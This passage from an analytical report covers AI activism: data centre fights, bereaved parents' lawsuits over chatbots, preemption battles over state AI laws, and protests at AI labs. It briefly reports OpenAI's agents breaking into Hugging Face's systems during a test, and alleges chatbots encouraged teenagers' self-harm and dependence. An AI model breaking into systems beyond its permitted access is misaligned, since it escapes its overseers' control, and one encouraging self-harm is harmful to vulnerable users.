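The national argument against a moratorium is that China would not slow down in return. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* adds that the leading country will set the rules for AI. This is the same fear of pacing alone shown in the first table of payoffs, where a company that did so got nothing. The objection is serious for a national moratorium but weak for Seattle's. Critics cannot easily claim both that blocked projects move to the next county and that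 blocking them gives China the lead, though both could be partly true if some projects move abroad.

### What companies have offered

Local opposition has given communities bargaining power. In October Amazon agreed never to build data centres on a former university campus in Loudoun County that it had bought for $427 million earlier in the year. It will also give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing. Associated Press' *Facing Pushback on Data Centers, Tech Giants are Promising Hosts More Money* (2026) reports that other technology giants were promising to accept fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets and pay more to the places that host their data centres. In July a House committee voted 52–0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades.

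Amazon's retreat changed what the company builds, so in a narrow sense it reached level 5. But these concessions all concern the terms on which a data centre is built, and none requires a company to test a model or delay its release. A city that made a building permit depend on AI safety tests would probably face a lawsuit, since planning law mostly deals with a building's effects on its surroundings. Generous terms may also end the opposition. President Trump has urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", and a resident who objected only to her electricity bill might accept it.

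### What residents say they want

According to Heatmap's analysis, water is the most common complaint in press reports. When Howell Township in Michigan considered a billion-dollar data centre in September 2025, almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned it. Electricity bills come up nearly everywhere. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people raised utility bills and data centres "almost every time". He also objects that companies choose marginalised and mainly Black communities for their data centres. In Ohio, where 55% of adults oppose data centres in their own communities, concern about bills and the grid was as strong in cities as in farming areas, according to a professor quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

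Seattle was unusual because many people there objected to AI itself. Speakers mentioned job losses, surveillance and mistrust of technology companies as well as water and power, and Juarez said she would stop AI altogether if she could. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Common Dreams that the public sees data centres as "the bridge to AI" and is unhappy about AI. Even there, news accounts of the meeting do not mention extinction. Landes (2026) argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters in November were deciding on costs and sites, and that the results should not be read as support for a ban on superintelligence. The wording of the ballot measures supports this reading, since they concern land, power and money.

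### Who stays, and who notices

A local victory could still matter if the people who won it went on to campaign about AI more widely. Washington AI Resistance did so after the Seattle vote, publishing a People's AI Bill of Rights with demands including a ban on facial recognition in consumer goods and a fee to offset the effects of automation on tax revenue. Its president, Lauren Redfield, is now one of the people who speak for the statewide coalition. But Redfield and her colleagues were organising on AI before anyone proposed the data centres, so their example is poor evidence that fighting a data centre leads residents to campaign about AI. In most places nobody has checked whether people kept campaigning after the project was stopped.

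Politicians have taken up the issue. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", and the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants an immediate moratorium. The Ohio professor warned against linking the results too directly to data centres, and Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. Their success could help a safety law by bringing in legislators who distrust AI companies. But that distrust could lead only to action on electricity prices, which are easier to explain and quicker to fix.

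### An uneasy alliance

People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about whether to join these campaigns. Those in favour point to turnout. Hundreds of Howell Township's about 8,000 residents came to the planning meeting. Six months later, the largest AI safety protest in American history drew 200 people, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Some at that protest were excited that "we have Bernie on our side".

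Others object that the two groups want different things. Some opponents of data centres think the industry uses talk of extinction as hype to promote its products. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, attended a joint protest in Britain and thought that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the event was a generic left-wing attack on big technology companies. Some campaigners also worry that legislators will come to see every limit on AI as left-wing environmentalism. But the founder of Conserve Ohio, a group opposed to data centres, said that at least 65% of its volunteers were longtime Republicans.

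A campaigner who cares about extinction can usually support a neighbour's complaint about electricity bills more honestly than one about water. Understanding AI judges that the water problem is greatly exaggerated, because factories, farms and leisure use far more. In Washington, data centres accounted for 0.6% of the water that people used in 2025 and 4.1% of the electricity, according to an advocacy group's figures in KPQ's *Washington's Data Center Debate Is Heating Up*. A single site can still strain a local supply. Tom's Hardware describes one that secretly drew 29 million gallons before neighbours noticed their water pressure falling. The claim about electricity is stronger, since data centres could use about 20% of American power by 2035, up from just under 6%.

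## Bereaved parents, chatbot laws and the vote to keep state AI rules

Data centre campaigns affect where companies build but not what their AI products do, which parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have challenged. About a year after the first parent sued, OpenAI added controls for teenagers to ChatGPT, and Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for anyone under 18. Parents also joined the opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

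### Two families go to court

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired them. She said Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to The Straits Times' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot*. She also said the company responded inadequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm.

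The companies argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument and let the case continue. Lawyers disagree about whether she also found that the chatbot was a product, which matters because product liability law does not cover services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Both are partly right, because Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, and only to decide whether the case could go ahead.

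In January 2026, before a jury had heard Garcia's case, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in four other cases from New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms. Other parents can therefore rely on Conway's early ruling, but they have no finding that a chatbot's design was defective or that it caused a death.

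Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability lets the family argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, without having to prove that the company was careless, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, says GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him psychologically dependent and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The family's lawyers also alleged that OpenAI could cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With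 Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reported. In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others against the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight cases in the original request to group them. Three of those who died were adults, one aged 48. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

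### What changed the companies' conduct

The companies made their main changes while several kinds of pressure were building at once.

| Date | Pressure | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | Garcia and then other families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces safety features for teenagers |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes the safeguards it hopes to improve, on the same day |
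| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven chatbot companies; Garcia and Matthew Raine testify to a Senate subcommittee on the 16th | OpenAI says on the 16th that it will estimate users' ages, and launches parental controls on the 29th |
| October 2025 | California enacts a chatbot law on the 13th; senators introduce a ban on companion chatbots for minors on the 28th | Character.AI announces on the 29th that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

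The best evidence that the lawsuits themselves had an effect is the changes Character.AI announced in December 2024. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* says the announcement followed two suits, and it came nine months before the FTC's demands and the Senate hearing. But the changes were modest, and 13-year-olds could still chat with the characters.

OpenAI's announcements are harder to interpret. A company can hardly design new safeguards on the day it is sued, so the Raines' suit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's announcement more than the content of its plans. OpenAI published its statement on estimating users' ages hours before the parents testified. It knew the date of the hearing and had good reason to announce something beforehand, so the prospect of the testimony could have prompted the statement.

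When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. It did not attribute the decision to the lawsuits, but a company being sued has good reason not to concede anything to the plaintiffs. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) and *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) both named the suits alongside political pressure. The lawsuits had also supplied much of the material for the news reports and the senators' questions, including records of the conversations.

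Money is the main rival explanation. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the company had talked with possible buyers and bankers. The company said minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it gave up little by restricting them. Yet a buyer would pay less for a company that faced a new lawsuit every few weeks, so the financial and legal motives are not really separate. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". She also mentions its struggles to earn revenue.

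These changes reach level 5 on the five-level scale because two AI companies altered their products. How much they protect teenagers is less clear. The Kentucky Attorney General, who has also sued Character.AI, argues that the company did not fully ban minors. According to the complaint, a newer feature still let minors set up scenes between bots, some of them romantic or explicit.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his death in April 2026, seven months after the company launched parental controls, which work only if a family sets them up. They say ChatGPT knew his age and did not alert them when he asked it about suicide 23 days before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested those claims.

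OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, as City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reported. Several of the suits had blamed that model, but OpenAI said few people still chose to use it, and low use alone would have been enough reason to withdraw it.

### Laws about children and chatbots

Garcia also campaigned for a California bill, SB 243, which state senator Steve Padilla introduced a few months after she sued. The law took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can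 sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law is level 4 on the scale because it is a binding rule in force, and Garcia's role in it is better documented than most campaigners' roles are.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could rule out certain foreseeable harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought it might amount to a complete ban for teenagers. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced a nearly complete ban for its own teenage users.

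Other states adopted their own safeguards in 2026 while Congress hesitated, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat). It would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and make it a crime for companies to let chatbots draw children into sexual conversations or push them towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, with bereaved parents in the room. Hawley told Fox News that the committee had overcome "a vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

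That lobbying may have had some success. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the committee narrowed the bill before approving it. The original version required age checks for AI systems in general, but the amended one requires them only for chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship or therapy. A company could argue that ChatGPT was not designed for that, and Adam Raine had started by asking it about homework. The bill's ban on encouraging self-harm would protect a user like him, but its age checks might not.

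There seem to be no reports of a full Senate vote on the bill. The House passed its own package of children's online safety measures in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called that package "toothless", and a Senate committee approved four rival bills in August, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported. Almost everyone in Congress wants to be seen protecting children from chatbots, and the committee votes have been nearly unanimous. They have so far produced no federal law, so the national effort remains at level 3.

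### Why the parents were persuasive

Garcia and the Raines could each tell legislators their son's name, the product he had used and what it had written to him. Warnings about AI usually include none of these details. Psychologists have found that people tend to help one identified victim more than victims described only by statistics, though the average effect across experiments is small. Messages about children also did well in the American survey that ranked warnings about AI.

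A sympathetic witness would have achieved less without a rule to ask for. "No open-ended chat for anyone under 18" is short, and a parent or reporter can check it in minutes by opening an account. Bloomington's ban on superintelligence had no comparable test. The rule also cost the company little, as did the cage-free egg pledges that Holden Karnofsky recommends as a model. A pause in training frontier models would cost AI companies far more, so they would resist it harder.

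No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no bereaved parents to campaign about one. The closest substitutes are insiders who describe what they have seen, and smaller incidents that resemble the feared catastrophe. Eight state attorneys general used such an incident when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mostly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and many of their examples concern children, suicide and violence. But *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also cite the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

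A state can sue a company for misleading consumers before anyone dies or is badly hurt, but only if the company broke a promise. A company could protect itself by testing its models better, but also by promising less.

Lawsuits also work less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the expected damage. Insurance could close part of the gap if the law required enough of it. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company may be unable to pay even ordinary claims.

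### The 99 to 1 vote

State laws on chatbots and catastrophic risk exist only because Congress has not pre-empted them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed President Trump's main budget bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband funding.

The ban's supporters included large technology companies, investors and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. The opposition was unusually broad. Forty attorneys general from both parties and more than 260 state lawmakers signed letters against the ban, and seventeen Republican governors wrote to the Senate's leaders opposing it. Child-safety groups and a group of parents whose children had died after harm online also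 opposed it. Musicians' organisations worried about losing laws such as Tennessee's, which protects singers against AI imitations of their voices. Conservatives including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, thought the ban favoured companies they distrusted.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the outcome. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a milder version that would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. She withdrew her support the next day, saying that the clause would let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

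The campaign persuaded fewer senators than the final vote suggests. Republicans had 53 seats and the Democrats opposed the ban, so four Republican defections were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, nobody gained by defending a ban that was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to strike his own clause. He blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal, so even an opponent of the campaign acknowledged that outside pressure had mattered.

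It is harder to tell which outsiders mattered most. Blackburn mentioned children first, but she also represents Nashville's musicians, and her party's governors wanted to keep their powers. The Raines cannot have influenced the vote, because they had not yet sued. Garcia had sued, and Cruz's compromise exempted child-safety laws, which suggests that he saw child safety as one of the ban's main weaknesses. No single group could claim the victory, though the parents made the ban embarrassing to defend.

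### An exemption for children

The ban's supporters tried again later in 2025 to add a similar clause to a defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The order asked officials to draft a national law, but told them not to propose overriding state protections for children. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued each time the administration has tried to override state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out his case.

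Results since then have been mixed. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. Colorado's legislators had been trying to soften the law since 2025, so the suits may only have sped up the change. In July the FTC proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and so have no force. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the industry's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

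The contest has since moved to a bill about frontier AI. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. State protections for minors would survive.

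Those three areas are the core of state laws on catastrophic risk, which were among the laws the Senate's vote saved in 2025. New York's legislature had passed one, the RAISE Act, weeks before that vote. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, eight days after Trump's order, once its sponsors had accepted changes that brought it closer to a California law on the same subject. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet reached level 4. Under the ten-year ban, the state could not have enforced it until 2035. The parents' coalition therefore protected a law that few parents had heard of. That protection is fragile, because each later attempt at pre-emption has exempted laws that protect children. Legislators who opposed the 2025 ban for children's sake could support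 a bill with that exemption, and the RAISE Act would then lose most of its allies.

The November election has made that outcome less likely for now. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Under that version, New York could keep any rule stricter than the federal one. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, one requires faster incident reports and the other more thorough audits. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects both parties to be interested in frontier AI rules, but warns that divided government makes any law uncertain.

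### Hard cases and fifty sets of rules

Judges have long warned that hard cases make bad law, because sympathy for one victim can produce a rule that is wrong for everyone else. The GUARD Act's age checks are the clearest example. To keep children away from companion chatbots, companies would have to verify every adult user's age, for instance with a government ID. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but had "questions and concerns" about the security of that data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that important definitions remain unclear even in the narrower version, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026). The bill also does less to protect adults, who accounted for most of the deaths in the first group of cases against OpenAI.

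Individual tragedies also cannot show whether chatbots make suicide more common. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure cited in The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimate. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. ChatGPT may also have helped some people. The families' records can still show that a chatbot responded terribly to a particular child, and a company can fix that without waiting for statistics on whether chatbots affect the suicide rate.

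The other objection is the cost of complying with many different state laws. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data they may keep to do it. He thinks small companies would suffer most and might leave some states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group's economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue based on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster, so the estimate is weak evidence about the cost of complying with different laws.

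The argument about small companies applies much more to chatbot laws than to the RAISE Act, which covers only a few very large developers. New York and California have made their frontier laws similar, which reduces the cost of complying with both. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who took part in the debate, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes a three-year ban on state rules. Because Congress has not acted, he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

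## Protests at AI companies: marches, hunger strikes and a missing safety report

People who fear a future catastrophe cannot sue over it the way the bereaved parents sued over their children's deaths. In 2025 and 2026, some of them instead protested, usually in small numbers, outside the offices of Google DeepMind in London and of Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco.

### A promise made in Seoul

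In 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety tests. When TechCrunch asked why there was no model card, the document in which a company describes a model and its tests, a Google manager replied that the release was "experimental". Days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said Google had broken its public commitments. Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific tests, which mentioned outside testers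 but did not name them.

In *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of its promise about assessing risks and explicitly breaking its promise about outsiders. The distinction is fair, because the passages PauseAI quotes set no deadline for publishing a report, so lateness alone is hard to call a breach. But Google had also declined to tell Fortune whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, which is the kind of thing it had promised to explain.

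On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. The event page showed 100 people signed up, though the number who came may differ. Loubser reports in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that the protesters staged a mock trial and that one man had flown in from Philadelphia. Google had published the card and the longer account of its tests by then, so the protest cannot have caused either. Criticism in the press is a better explanation. PauseAI still wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say for each release who had tested the model and when.

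### Sixty parliamentarians and a partial answer

On 29 August PauseAI published a letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, that made the same demands of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, of whom 14 are MPs, 22 are in the House of Lords and 27 are in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for support. The signatories included a former defence secretary and the Bishop of Oxford, who compared Google to a carmaker inviting the public to report when the brakes fail.

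Google replied that it was keeping its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It also gave TIME some of the information it had withheld in April. The AI Security Institute and the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model, but the institute had received it only after the public release. Google therefore met part of one demand for one model, and the institute's late access supported the campaigners' complaint about testing before deployment.

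Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was close by. Other companies had done as badly or worse. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Critics can reasonably object that shaming a company for keeping a promise late teaches others to promise less. But a voluntary commitment has little value if nobody checks it. British politicians also have more influence over a company headquartered in London than over one in California.

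### Did later reports come sooner?

Google's record since then is better, but uneven.

| Model | First release | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, to the public | Short card after 22 days, specific tests after 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025, to the public | Card and a report on severe risks with the release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Only a summary of the tests for severe risks |
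| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected cyber defenders | 14-page card and 217-page report in October |

In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, published at the model's launch, Pichai and his colleagues pointed readers to the model card, named the same three testing firms and said the AI Security Institute had received early access. A launch-day article in The Stack quoted the report on severe risks. However, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell which tester found what.

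The detail disappeared again with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. This was consistent with what Google had told Fortune earlier, that it would publish a full report "once per model family". That policy lets a company release a much stronger model under a slightly higher version number and say little about it.

The Argon report is far longer than its predecessors and has separate sections on outside testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks. Google published its post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, 13 days after announcing the model. By PauseAI's definition, the delay counts only if the public could use Argon before then, and it is unclear when wider access began.

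The campaign may have had some influence on these changes, since Gemini 3 came out less than three months after the letter. But European rules on the most capable models had applied since August 2025, and Google had signed the accompanying code of practice. By the time of Argon, a California law also required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Google attributed its fuller reporting to how fast models were improving, in a passage Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Publishing test results on the day of release is a change in conduct, level 5 on the five-level scale, but nobody can say how much of it is due to PauseAI. Google does not seem to have adopted a public definition of deployment or a timetable, which only the campaigners were asking for.

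### Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately. He ended the strike after 30 days, during which he took vitamins and electrolytes, according to Morgan (2026).

Within days Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. They wanted Google to pledge to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. Understanding AI reports that they spent two and a half weeks there and stopped for health reasons. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Trazzi's strike lasted a week. Both accounts could be right if the two men stopped eating for different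 lengths of time.

The two demands correspond to different choices in the first table of payoffs. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to pace alone, which gives a company nothing if its rival races. Trazzi and Sheremet asked for a conditional promise that would require Google to give up almost nothing until its rivals made the same promise. If every company made the promise publicly, each would have better reason to expect restraint from the others. The weakness is that a company can safely make such a promise while believing the condition will never be met.

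Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but neither company responded. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part. He answered "I think so", and Trazzi counts the protest as a success partly because of this answer. It is weak evidence of success, because Hassabis was answering on the spot and committed Google to nothing, and it is unclear whether the strike prompted the question. The coverage puts the strikes at level 1, and Hassabis's answer falls short of level 2.

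Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest cannot put pressure on a company and that protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying". But a hunger strike works best against someone who would be blamed for the striker's death. A government has a duty of care towards a prisoner who refuses food, while a company has no obvious duty towards someone on hunger strike outside its office.

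### Two hundred people on a Saturday

On 21 March 2026 about 200 people joined Trazzi's "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco, compared with roughly 25 at earlier American AI safety protests. Nate Soares and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, spoke outside Anthropic. Several other speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves.

The marchers again wanted a conditional pause. Trazzi told Understanding AI that he had looked for a demand that people inside the companies could support, rather than trying to attract the largest possible crowd. He was mainly addressing Anthropic employees who had joined believing the company would "scale responsibly". Leaving out the details of a pause, which are technical and divisive, helped bring more people together. It also left open who would decide that every company had stopped and what a company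 could still do during the pause.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly. Its chief executive called for a slower pace six months later, but by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the break-in is a much more likely cause than a march of 200 people.

Campaigners have also planned a march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A little over 1,000 people had committed to it at one count in 2026, which would be five times the San Francisco turnout. There seem to be no reports that the march has taken place.

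### What a crowd can achieve

Protesters first hope to get attention. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters used violence, news coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the protests from other causes, and estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points in 1968. Nonviolent protest was especially effective when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. If an AI company ignores a protester, reporters have much less to write about.

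A large crowd also shows politicians and other citizens how many people care. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, at which American conservatives protested against taxes and government spending. Rain kept people away in some places for reasons unrelated to local politics, which let the researchers isolate the effect of attendance. Each additional protester brought the Republicans roughly 7 to 14 extra votes in the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives. At that rate, 200 marchers would bring at most 2,800 votes. That estimate is generous, because the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters, local groups that kept working after the rallies, and a party to vote for.

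Trazzi relies more on employees. He said support from Google's staff had been crucial to the hunger strike. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a military AI contract after thousands of its employees signed a petition. But the employees organised that petition themselves, and nobody seems to have counted how many have spoken up or resigned because of a protest outside. If the most worried employees resigned, the company would lose the people most likely to object from within.

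Finally, radicals may make moderates look more reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, covering the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims did not have this effect. In related experiments, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movement that used them.

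AI campaigners might benefit from this contrast, since PauseAI forbids illegal action and Stop AI has blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. But people must be able to tell the two groups apart, and their names and aims are very similar. No study seems to have measured opinion before and after an AI protest. Social Change Lab said in a 2025 report, quoted by Transformer, that movements might be "particularly well-suited" to a technology that develops so quickly and unpredictably, but it drew mainly on experience outside AI.

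### The lockdown at OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence in any form.

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses humans, and it calls nonviolent resistance the only answer. Its members had been arguing about the group's message that autumn. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to talk about more than extinction because people who are too frightened "just kind of shut down". Morgan reports that a co-founder who apparently disliked the change stormed out during planning that month. In February 2026 Reichstadter, who had left the group, was still awaiting trial with one of its members over protests at OpenAI a year earlier. The group hoped that the trial would put the danger of extinction before a jury. An investigator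 had served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage.

Later incidents include the petrol bomb and the shooting at Altman's home in April 2026. There have been few such incidents, and no campaign group called for any of them. They can still damage a group, because it cannot control who joins its forum. After the lockdown, Transformer opened an article about whether AI safety should become a mass movement by describing the alleged threat. Wasow found the same change of subject, on a much larger scale, in 1960s newspapers.

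### Quiet work or mass protest

People who prefer to work with officials rather than protest helped to shape President Biden's order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing rules in the European Union's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the companies have also won computing power for their work. Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to bring in passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has conceded that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

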